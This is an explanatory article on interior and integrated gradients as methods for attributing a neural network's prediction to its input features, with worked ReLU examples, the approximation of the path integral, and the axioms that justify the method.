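# Interior gradients: measuring feature importance with gradients of scaled-down inputs

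## What a gradient says about a feature, and where it misleads

Interior gradients help identify which parts of an input, such as which pixels of a photograph, mattered to a neural network's prediction. To compute them, one scales the input down in steps and takes the gradient of the network's output at each step. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) proposed them in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* because an older, simpler measure, the gradient at the input itself, can be tiny for a feature that clearly matters.

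A neural network is a function that takes numbers as input and outputs numbers. A feature is one of the input numbers. A colour image has three features per pixel, its red, green and blue values, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features. In text, a feature is one coordinate of a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network.

An image classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each class it can recognise. Logits can take any value. A final step, the softmax, converts them into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The softmax score of class c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k, where S_c is the logit of c. People commonly read this score as a probability.

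A neural network has layers of simple units between its input and output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so when a unit's sum is negative, small changes to its inputs don't change its output. This causes many of the problems described below.

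### From coefficients to gradients

In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, S(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, so practitioners can easily judge importance by looking at the coefficients w. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017), a post by the three Google researchers about their work, describes the usual practice of multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value and sorting the products. Together, the products account for the whole score except the constant.

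A deep network has millions of coefficients spread over many layers, and no single one belongs to a pixel. The gradient is the natural substitute. It is a list of slopes, one per feature, each giving the rate at which the output rises as that feature increases while the others stay put. For a linear model the gradient equals the coefficients, whatever the input. For a deep network it varies from input to input, and the gradient at x₀ defines the linear function that best matches the network right around x₀:

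F(x) ≈ F(x₀) + ∇F(x₀) · (x − x₀)

Back-propagation computes the slopes for all the features in one backward pass. Training uses the same procedure to compute slopes with respect to the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the slopes are with respect to the features. From here on, "plain gradient" means the gradient at the actual input.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, used the gradient of a class's probability to explain single predictions. The sign of each entry shows whether the probability rises or falls as the feature increases, and the size shows how strongly the feature influences it. Their best evidence that the plain gradient can recover real knowledge from a smooth model comes from chemistry. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, whose probabilities vary smoothly, to predict whether a compound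 causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. Then they ranked the substructures by average gradient. Nine of the ten that chemists already knew to be mutagenic came close to the top, with a mean rank of 19, and the five known to counteract them had a mean rank of 138. The gradients also reproduced a known exception. Epoxide groups tend to make molecules mutagenic but don't have this effect in steroids, where the epoxide gradient was just below zero.

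Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried the idea over to deep image classifiers. They took the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every colour value and drew the result as an image, which they called a saliency map. A pixel has three gradients and a map needs one brightness, so something has to combine them. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three magnitudes. Sundararajan and colleagues add the magnitudes up, and they start from the softmax score instead of the logit:

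importance of pixel (i, j) = |∂F/∂R| + |∂F/∂G| + |∂F/∂B|

If a pixel's three gradients are 0.02, −0.03 and 0.01, their absolute values sum to 0.06 and have a maximum of 0.03. The signed gradients would sum to zero. Taking absolute values drops the signs under either method, so increasing the value of a pixel that looks bright in the map may lower the score.

Simonyan and colleagues argued that the bright pixels in a saliency map, where the gradient is large, are those that need to be "changed the least to affect the class score the most", and that these can be expected to lie on the object. That expectation is an empirical guess, and it partly held up. They turned saliency maps into bounding boxes using colour segmentation and got 46.4% error in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, without training on object locations. The winner, which did train on them, had 29.9%. The maps therefore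 carry some information about where objects are, but they are also messy. *SmoothGrad* (2017), a paper on cleaning them up, describes the match between raw gradient maps and the regions a person would pick out as "rough at best".

### How one ReLU can hide a feature

The failure that worried Sundararajan and colleagues needs no deep network. Take one feature x and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

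At x = 0 the ReLU gives 1 and the output is 0. The output rises with slope 1 until x = 1. Beyond that, the ReLU's argument is negative, so the ReLU gives 0 and the output stays at 1. Suppose the actual input is x = 2. The output is 1 there and 0 at x = 0, and since x is the only feature, the entire rise is due to x. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Multiplying the gradient by the input, as one would with a linear model's coefficients, also gives zero.

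With a second feature, the gradient can also rank the features in the wrong order. Let g(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + 0.1x₂, and let the input be x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1. The output is 1.1, of which x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 0.1. The gradient is 0 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, so a saliency map would show x₂ at full brightness and x₁ as black.

The softmax can also make gradients small. The slope of a softmax score p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.006 at p = 0.994. With two classes, this shrinks every feature's gradient by the same factor, so a map that rescales its brightest pixel to white will look unchanged. A switched-off ReLU distorts the map more because it removes the gradient for some features but not others.

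This problem was known before 2016. Baehrens and colleagues had already asked, "What can we do, if the derivative is zero?" They noted that at a peak of the probability, the second derivatives still show which features matter, though not in which direction. Where the function is flat, they acknowledged, second derivatives give no meaningful explanation either. They therefore don't help with the ReLU example, which is flat at x = 2 and has a second derivative of zero there.

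### Two meanings of "importance"

The gradient of zero in the ReLU example is correct, because a small change in x at x = 2 does not change the output. But "importance" can mean either what a small change would do now or what produced the score. The gradient measures the first, so it misleads a user who wants to know the second.

Sensitivity to a feature and the feature's contribution to the score can differ even in a linear model. Let S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10. A small change to x₁ has six times the effect of an equal change to x₂, but x₂ contributes 5 to the score and x₁ only 3. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses a similar example to distinguish local attribution, the response to tiny changes around the input, from global attribution, a feature's effect measured against a baseline, which is a reference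 input that represents the feature's absence. ("Global" here still concerns a single prediction.) *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, reserves the word "attribution" for splitting one prediction into per-feature contributions, so under its definition the plain gradient measures sensitivity, not attribution. The survey also warns against reading either kind of number as a real-world causal effect. Both describe the network's function, and a network that predicts illness from an X-ray may rely on features that don't cause the illness.

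The pixels that would raise a classifier's score if changed may not be the ones that explain its decision. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a classifier that correctly labels a picture of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels in the right way would reveal more of the rooster and probably raise the score, so it makes sense for a sensitivity map to highlight them, though nobody would say the flowers are why the network classified the picture as a rooster.

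Sensitivity is the right thing to measure for some purposes. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez put a grey square in a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing, and its gradients showed that it relied on the square. When they added a penalty on gradients in the irrelevant region to the training objective, the network learned to classify the digits without using the square. They write that input gradients are "exactly what is required" for constraining a decision boundary, but acknowledge that the gradients can be uninformatively small far from the boundary. In their digit maps, the gradients sometimes marked blank areas where an added stroke would turn one digit into another, while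 LIME, a method that deletes and restores chunks of the image, was better at picking out the body of the digit.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the gradient needs no reference value, whereas any method that switches features off needs a definition of "off", and a good one is hard to choose. A black pixel is one of several options. Anyone who replaces the plain gradient with a method that comes closer to measuring what produced the score has to make this choice.

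### The reflex camera

Sundararajan and colleagues open their argument with a photograph of a camera. Their network, a 22-layer GoogLeNet image classifier that they call Inception, labelled it "reflex camera" with a softmax score of 0.9938. They computed the plain gradient of that score, summed its magnitudes over the colour channels, and brightened or dimmed each pixel of the photograph according to its sum. Most of the bright pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it, although one would expect them to be on the camera, or perhaps on its lens cap.

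Either the network relied on those regions in some way that a person would not guess, or the gradient was a poor guide to what the network relied on. To find out which, the researchers blacked out regions to the left of the camera and above it and reran the network. The label stayed the same and the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. They then computed the gradient for the blacked-out image, and most of the bright pixels still fell outside the camera. They concluded that the removed regions were irrelevant to the classification and that the gradient was misleading.

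The conclusion is a little stronger than the test supports. Suppose a score behaves like 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with both features equal to 1. Deleting either one leaves the output at 1, and deleting both brings it to 0. Each feature looks irrelevant when tested alone, though together they account for the whole score. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call this a common pitfall of scoring features by deletion. So the background might also have supported the label, even though the camera alone was enough. Blacking out the camera and keeping the background would test that. The experiment does show that the network could score above 0.99 without the brightest regions. A map that leaves most of the camera dim is therefore a bad account of where the score came from, even if it accurately shows where small changes would move it.

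The example is also a single photograph, which is enough to refute the idea that bright pixels always account for the prediction, but not to show how often they don't. The researchers looked at more images and report that gradients "often" missed the relevant pixels, but they judged relevance by eye and concede that this method is open to cherry-picking.

The 2017 post on Unofficial Google Data Science gives a second example, which can be checked numerically rather than by eye. The same kind of network labelled a picture "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961, and the plain gradient highlighted pixels below a bridge. The gradient multiplied by the input, summed over all features, was 0.000046. By the linear approximation above, that sum is the predicted drop in score from the photograph to a completely black image. The real drop is nearly the whole score, because the network gives a black image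 a fireboat score close to zero. The gradient at the photograph was correct, but extrapolating from it underestimated the drop by a factor of more than 20,000, so the score must have risen somewhere else between the black image and the photograph. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan therefore proposed computing the gradient, which any deep-learning library can do, at scaled-down copies of the input all along that path.

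## How the scaled inputs are built and their gradients added up

For an image, the scaled inputs are darker copies of the same picture, made by multiplying every colour value by a scaling factor α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the result is the original image, and at α = 0 it is black. At α = 0.2, a pixel's red, green and blue values of 200, 100 and 50 become 40, 20 and 10. The network does not change. Sundararajan and colleagues call the scaled images counterfactuals, because the network could have received them as inputs but did not.

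Interior gradients are the gradients of the network's output at all of these images:

InteriorGrads(x) = { ∇F(αx) : 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 }

Here F is the softmax score of the class that scores highest on the original photograph. This class stays fixed along the path, even if a very dark copy would get a different label. The slopes are taken with respect to the colour values of the scaled image. An easy mistake in code is to differentiate F(αx) with respect to the original x, which multiplies every slope by α and so gives the darkest images less weight.

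The set includes the plain gradient, at α = 1, so it holds at least as much information. It is also much larger, since fifty scaled copies of a 224 by 224 image yield about 7.5 million slopes. Sundararajan and colleagues draw a map for each α as they do for the plain gradient, by summing each pixel's absolute slopes over the three colours. One can view the maps one at a time or as an animation in order of α, which shows the bright regions moving around the picture.

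### The camera at low and high α

At low α, the most important pixels in the maps of the "reflex camera" photograph lie on the camera. As α increases, the region above the camera gains importance, and the last map is the misleading one that the plain gradient produced. The post on Unofficial Google Data Science reports a similar change for the "fireboat" picture, where the boat and its spout of water stand out at low α and the area around the boat gains relative importance as α increases.

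Each map has its own brightness scale, so viewers can't compare brightness between maps. On a common scale, the last few fireboat maps would look almost black. A separate plot for the camera shows that the average pixel importance was much larger at low α and nearly zero at high α.

Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that the gradients at low α mainly determine the final score. This is broadly right, since the score can't rise much where all its slopes are tiny. But large slopes don't guarantee a rise, because positive and negative slopes can cancel. The pixel importance discards the signs of the slopes, so it can't show how much of the score comes from each part of the path.

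The researchers also speculate that the network first recognises distinctive patterns and then fine-tunes its prediction using weaker ones. The animation suggests this sequence, but the maps show only which pixels the score responds to at each brightness. They can't show the order in which the network uses those pixels on the original photograph, because α measures brightness and the network processes every scaled image, including the original, in a complete pass through all its layers.

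### A network with two features

A small example makes the remaining steps easy to check by hand. Let

F(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x₁ − x₂)

with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). At the baseline the ReLU receives 1 and the output is 0. At the input it receives −2, so it gives 0 and the output is 1. The plain gradient at the input is (0, 0), because the ReLU is switched off there.

Each scaled input has the form (α, α), and its output is 1 − ReLU(1 − 3α). The output rises with slope 3 until α = 1/3 and then stays at 1.

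| α | Scaled input | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (2, 1) |
| 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | (2, 1) |
| 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) |

The interior gradients are thus (2, 1) for α below 1/3 and (0, 0) above it. Their average over the whole path is (2/3, 1/3). Each feature's attribution is its average gradient times its change from baseline to input, which is 1 for both features. The attributions are therefore 2/3 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂, and they add up to the output of 1.

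Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that scaling works in real networks for a similar reason. As the input grows from a suitable baseline, various units switch on, and the path passes through many of the events that contribute to the prediction. In the example there is only one such event, the ReLU reaching zero, and the plain gradient misses it because it is computed only at the end of the path. The argument is informal, and a straight path covers only a tiny part of a space with 150,528 dimensions.

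### The integral along a path

The general definition allows any smooth path from the baseline to the input. Let γ(α) be the point on the path at α, with γ(0) = x′, the baseline, and γ(1) = x, the input. The attribution of feature i is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · dγᵢ/dα dα

The derivative dγᵢ/dα is the rate at which feature i changes along the path. Multiplying it by the slope of F with respect to that feature gives the rate at which the feature's change raises or lowers the output at that point. The integral adds up these effects along the path.

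On a straight path, γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), and every feature changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The constant moves outside the integral, leaving the formula for integrated gradients:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Since α runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is the average slope for feature i along the path. If the baseline is a black image, x′ is zero and the points on the path are the scaled images αx.

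Sundararajan and colleagues trace the formula to the economics of cost-sharing, where F is the cost of a project as a function of the participants' demands and the attributions are the shares of that cost they each pay. The straight path corresponds to a cost-sharing method that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974.

### Why the attributions add up

Integrated gradients have a property called completeness: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The proof takes two steps. Write g(α) = F(γ(α)) for the output along the path. By the chain rule, its slope is the sum of the features' contributions:

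dg/dα = Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · dγᵢ/dα

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). On the right is the sum of the attributions. Therefore

Σᵢ Aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

In the two-feature example, dg/dα is 2 + 1 = 3 up to α = 1/3 and 0 afterwards, so its integral is 1.

The chain rule requires slopes, but a ReLU has none at zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* assumes that F is differentiable at every point of the straight path, while Sundararajan and colleagues require only that it be differentiable almost everywhere. Crossing an isolated kink, as the example does at α = 1/3, doesn't affect the result, because the output stays continuous and a single point adds nothing to an integral. A path that runs along a kink can make the attributions ambiguous. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the ReLU's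 argument is zero at every step. The attributions are 0 and 0 if the software sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0, and 1 and −1 if it sets the slope to 1. Both pairs sum to zero, the correct change in output. This case is unlikely to occur with a real image, but it shows that individual attributions can depend on a software convention even when completeness holds.

If the output at the baseline is close to zero, as it is for Inception with a black image, the attributions add up to nearly the whole prediction. The choice of baseline affects much more than this total, as a later section explains.

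Scoring features by deletion doesn't guarantee the correct total. In the two-feature example, either feature is enough alone, so deletion assigns zero to both. If the output were x₁x₂ instead, deleting either feature would lower it from 1 to 0, and the two drops would add up to 2. Integrated gradients would assign each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the correct total most useful when the score itself matters, not only the ranking of the classes, because it puts every attribution in the units of the score.

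Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. In the two-feature example, suppose the path first raises x₁ from 0 to 1 and then raises x₂. The output reaches 1 when x₁ is 0.5, so the attributions are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If x₂ rises first, they are 0 and 1. The straight path gives 2/3 and 1/3. All three pairs satisfy completeness, so choosing the straight path needs some other justification, such as the further axioms in the next section. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) criticizes the straight line for changing all features uniformly. Its own path brings in the dominant structure first, using singular value decomposition, which splits an image into components ordered by strength.

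A picture of the attributions may not preserve the total either. Sundararajan and colleagues again add up the absolute values of each pixel's attributions over the three colours, so a pixel whose attributions cancel out still looks bright. The signed attributions are the ones to use when accounting for the score.

### Replacing the integral with a sum

For a deep network one can rarely work out the integral exactly. The usual approximation is a Riemann sum, which takes the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages:

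IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Each point lies at the right-hand end of its step, so the sum includes the input itself but leaves out the baseline. In pseudocode:

```
function integrated_gradients(F, x, baseline, m):
    total = 0 for every feature
    for k = 1 to m:
        point = baseline + (k / m) * (x - baseline)
        total = total + gradient of F at point
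    return (x - baseline) * total / m
```

The Python function in the Unofficial Google Data Science post does the same with a black baseline and 50 steps. Both versions need only the network's gradient, not access to its layers. The gradients at different points don't depend on one another, so a program can compute them in batches.

In the two-feature example, only points with α below 1/3 contribute. Five steps put points at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and only the one at 0.2 has a non-zero gradient. The approximate attributions are 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6 instead of 1. Ten steps give 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9, and a hundred give 0.66 and 0.33, which add up to 0.99. Adding steps doesn't always bring the sum closer to 1, since four steps give 0.75 and five give 0.6.

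One can detect these shortfalls without knowing the true attributions by comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference between the network's outputs on the input and on the baseline. The documentation for Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, a widely available implementation, describes an option to return the gap between these two values alongside the attributions. A large gap means the path needs more steps or better-placed ones.

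*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), a paper on networks that process graphs, proves that the gap between the total of the computed attributions and F(x) − F(x′) is exactly the error in approximating the path integral for that total. The proof reuses the derivation of completeness. Exact attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), so any gap must come from replacing the integral with a sum.

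The gap measures only the error in the total, however, and errors in individual attributions can cancel. Consider

F(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 3x₁) + 2·ReLU(3x₂ − 2)

at (1, 1), with the baseline at zero. The exact attributions are 1 and 2. Five right-endpoint steps give 0.6 and 2.4, so both numbers are wrong by 0.4, yet they add up to exactly 3 and the check finds no error. The earlier example has the opposite problem. With five steps its total is 40% too low, but the ratio between the two features is already correct. A large gap therefore proves that the approximation is poor, while a small one is only encouraging. It is safer to double the number of steps as well and see whether the individual attributions move.

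*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) combines both checks. It divides a change in output among routes through the network instead of input features, but it has the same integration problem. For 1,012 validation images of one class and a black baseline, the completeness gap was below 1% of the change in output even at the coarsest setting. Since the exact contribution of a single route is unknown, the paper used the results at 512 steps as a reference. At 64 steps, the errors for individual routes were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical route's contribution.

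Evenly spaced steps waste effort where the gradient hardly changes. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper bound on the error and picks sample points that minimise it. For a left-endpoint sum of a function h, the bound is

error ≲ ½ · Σₖ |h′(αₖ)| · (αₖ₊₁ − αₖ)²

Here h′ is the slope of h. If the steps are equal, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the bound. The algorithm places its points closer together where the gradient changes quickly.

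Unlike the completeness check, the bound relies on the gradient changing smoothly, which a ReLU doesn't guarantee. In the two-feature example, the function to integrate is 3 up to α = 1/3 and 0 afterwards. Its slope is zero at every sample point, so the bound is zero, but five left-endpoint steps give a total of 1.2 instead of 1. A large network has many ReLUs that switch at different points, so its gradient may change more gradually and the bound may work better.

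### Averaging and multiplying are separate changes

Integrated gradients average the slopes over the path and multiply the average by the input minus the baseline. The plain gradient does neither, and gradient times input, the older method from the previous section, multiplies but doesn't average. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) points out that the Riemann sum reduces to the gradient method when it has a single step and an all-zero baseline. That step lies at the input itself, so the formula becomes the plain gradient multiplied by the input.

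The effect of multiplying isn't visible at the input (1, 1), because both features change by the same amount along the path. At (0.5, 2), the scaled input is (0.5α, 2α). Since 2 × 0.5α + 2α is again 3α, the output along the path and the interior gradients are the same as before. But x₂ now changes four times as much as x₁, so multiplying reverses the ranking.

| Method | Averages over the path | Multiplies by input minus baseline | At (1, 1) | At (0.5, 2) |
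|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | no | no | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | no | yes | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Averaged interior gradients | yes | no | (2/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 2/3) |

Averaging recovers the signal that the switched-off ReLU hides. Multiplying turns slopes into contributions and is necessary for completeness. At (0.5, 2) the averaged slopes happen to add up to 1, but at (2, 2) they would add up to 1/2, although the output is still 1. Multiplying also guarantees that a feature equal to its baseline value gets an attribution of zero. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore always gets zero attribution, even if the network relies on its being dark.

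Captum has a setting that turns the multiplication off. Its documentation calls the result a local attribution, and the multiplied version a global one.

In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues compare maps of integrated gradients with maps of the plain gradient. These differ in both the averaging and the multiplication by the image, so either could explain an improvement. In the post on Unofficial Google Data Science, they multiply the plain gradient by the image before drawing it, so that comparison isolates the effect of the averaging.

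An average can also give some parts of the path more weight than others. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws baselines at random from the straight path and averages the integrated gradients computed from each. The paper proves that this equals a single integral in which the weight never decreases as α grows. If the baselines are spread evenly, the weight is α itself, the same as when one mistakenly differentiates with respect to the unscaled input. In the two-feature example at (1, 1), the attributions shrink to 1/9 and 1/18. They add up to only 1/6 because the weight is largest near the end of the path, where the gradient is zero. The missing 5/6 is the average output along the path minus the output at the baseline, which matches the paper's formula.

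### Molecules and words

The method works on any numerical features that can shrink towards a baseline, even if scaling them has a less obvious meaning than scaling an image. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. The network receives each atom's type as a one-hot vector, a list with 1 in the position for that type and 0 everywhere else. Pairs of atoms have features for the type of bond between them or their distance in the molecule's graph. Scaling multiplies all these features by α, so a carbon atom encoded as (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.3, 0, 0) at α = 0.3.

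No molecule has such an encoding. The researchers argue that the scaled features are still valid inputs, because the network operates on real numbers and all the values stay between 0 and 1. This shows that the network can compute an output for them, but not that the output reflects anything it learned from real molecules. Completeness holds whether or not it does, so it isn't evidence either way.

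When the features are one-hot, multiplying by the input gives every position that holds 0 an attribution of zero, which leaves a short list of numbers for the atoms and bonds that are present. For one molecule, the pairs joined by a bond contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%. If the all-zero input scores close to zero, completeness implies that the atoms contributed the remaining 57%.

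Text needs an extra step because a network receives each word as an identification number. Halving the number 4,000 gives 2,000, which identifies an unrelated word. In another implementation, documented by Seldon, users of text models therefore compute the gradients at the embedding layer, where the values are continuous. Each attribution then belongs to a single coordinate of an embedding, so users have to combine the attributions for each word into one number. Adding them with their signs preserves the total.

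Sundararajan and colleagues tried this on an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word. The network was trained to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. They multiplied the embeddings of all the preceding words by the same α. After "the shareholders claimed more", the network's score for "than" was 0.5307.

| Word | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
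| the | −0.1814 | 0.0007 |
| shareholders | −0.1363 | −0.0021 |
| claimed | 0.1890 | 0.0054 |
| more | 0.6609 | −0.0009 |
| Total | 0.5322 | 0.0031 |

Integrated gradients give a positive attribution to "more", which often comes before "than" in English, while the plain gradient gives it a slightly negative number. A softmax score can't be negative, so the exact attributions can't add up to more than 0.5307. The computed total is 0.0015 higher than that because it uses a finite number of steps, but this excess is too small to affect the ranking here.

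The path for text does not have to start at zero. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a measure of uncertainty in language models, runs paths between a prompt's embeddings and 128 prepared sets of reference embeddings. It uses 2,048 points for five of the references and 512 for each of the others.

### From interior to integrated gradients

The 2016 paper presents interior gradients as its method and integrated gradients as one way to summarise them. It already contains the path integral, the proof of completeness and the Riemann sum. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) made integrated gradients their method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In the abstract, they name it Integrated Gradients and derive its design from axioms, properties any attribution method ought to have, instead of from maps at different brightness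 levels.

The code page by Dhamdhere, Mudrakarta and colleagues credits the ICML paper with introducing integrated gradients and lists "Path-Integrated Gradients" as another name. The ICML paper did introduce the axiomatic argument, but the name "integrated gradients" and the formula had already appeared in November 2016. The 2016 definition allowed any smooth path, whereas the term now usually refers to a straight path.

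## What can be proved about the method

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms in 2017 because no test they could think of separated faults in the attribution method from faults in the altered data or the network. If deleting the highest-ranked pixels lowers a network's score, the ranking may be good, or the network may be reacting to a picture unlike anything in its training data. If the highest-ranked pixels lie off the object, as they did for the camera, the cause may be the method or the network. A proof concerns the method alone, but it can exclude only those faults that someone has thought to write an axiom against.

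### The axioms besides completeness

Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this on the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where it gives the only feature zero attribution at x = 2. Integrated gradients satisfy sensitivity because every feature that stays at its baseline value gets zero attribution. By completeness, the attributions sum to the change in output, so the one feature that differs gets an attribution equal to that change.

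Sundararajan and colleagues state more generally that completeness implies sensitivity. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this can fail for paths that double back. An example is F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 1), where only x₁ differs and the output rises from 0 to 1. The path lowers x₂ to 0, raises x₁ to 1, and then returns x₂ to 1. Raising x₁ has no effect while x₂ is 0, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. These attributions sum to the change in output, as completeness requires, but they violate sensitivity because x₁ gets no credit even though it is the only feature that differs between the baseline and the input.

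Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. This matters because two training runs can end with different weights but the same outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues use this pair:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

When x₁ is at least 1, the two outer ReLUs have the same input. When x₁ is below 1, both outputs are zero. So f and g are the same function, and both equal 1 at (3, 1). On the straight path from (0, 0), the scaled input is (3α, α). The output is zero until α = 1/2 and has gradient (1, −1) after that. For both networks, the attributions are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 for x₁ and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5 for x₂.

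DeepLift, a rival method, replaces each unit's slope with the change in its output between baseline and input, divided by the change in what the unit receives, and multiplies these ratios back through the layers. In f, what the outer ReLU receives goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so its ratio is 1/2, which halves the contributions of 3 and −1. In g, the outer ReLU has a ratio of 1, but the output of the ReLU on x₁ rises by only 2 as x₁ rises by 3.

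| Method | Attributions for f | Attributions for g |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLift | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the output backwards by similar rules, also gives different answers for f and g.

Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the problem to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but not, in general, for ratios over a finite step. The inequality they give to show this is actually an equality, because the change in the intermediate value cancels out. The ratios multiply correctly when there is a single feature. The problem arises when one unit combines several features, because its single ratio then applies to all of them. The constant −1 shrinks the contributions of both features in f, but only that of x₁ in g.

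Gradient-based methods have this property only where the slopes exist. The function max(x₁, x₂) has no slopes anywhere on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, conclude that integrated gradients are undefined there. Software that sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0 still returns numbers, but they depend on how max is written. It gives (0, 1) for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and (1, 0) for ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁.

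The other axioms are simpler. One is that a feature the function doesn't use must get zero attribution. With F = x₁², for instance, the slope for x₂ is zero everywhere, so its attribution is also zero.

Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two functions to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. For example, at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the attributions are (1, 0) for x₁ and (1/2, 1/2) for x₁x₂, so those for 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ are 3(1, 0) + 2(1/2, 1/2) = (4, 1). The property applies to averaging two networks' softmax scores, but not to averaging their logits before the softmax, because the softmax isn't linear.

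Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the output, as with x₁ and x₂ in a sigmoid of x₁ + x₂. Under the symmetry condition, such features must get equal attributions whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A path that raises x₁ before x₂ violates this condition. For the function x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), it attributes 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.

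The plain gradient already satisfies implementation invariance, linearity, symmetry and the rule on unused features, so sensitivity and completeness are the only properties on this list that integrated gradients add.

### What the method owes to cost sharing

Most of these axioms, like the formula itself, come from the economics of cost sharing. Suppose several towns share a water plant, xᵢ is the amount that town i orders, and F(x) is the total cost. Aumann and Shapley's rule scales all the orders up from zero in proportion and averages each town's marginal cost along the way. Each town pays this average times its order. The marginal costs are the interior gradients, and the bills are the integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Completeness means that the bills add up to the total cost. A town whose order adds nothing to the cost pays nothing. If the plant provides two services with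 separate costs, linearity means that each town's total bill is the sum of its bills for the two services.

The Shapley value, an older idea from the same literature, divides the change in output among the features differently. It switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over every possible order. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3).

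On the straight path the scaled input is (α, 3α), so x₁ is always the smaller feature. The gradient is therefore (1, 0) throughout, and the attributions are (1, 0). The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be switched on. In each order, the first feature has no effect because the other is still 0, and the second raises the output to 1. The average is (1/2, 1/2).

Each answer adds up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". Lowering x₂ from 3 to 2 would not change the output, which supports (1, 0), but lowering it to 0 would reduce the output to 0, which supports (1/2, 1/2).

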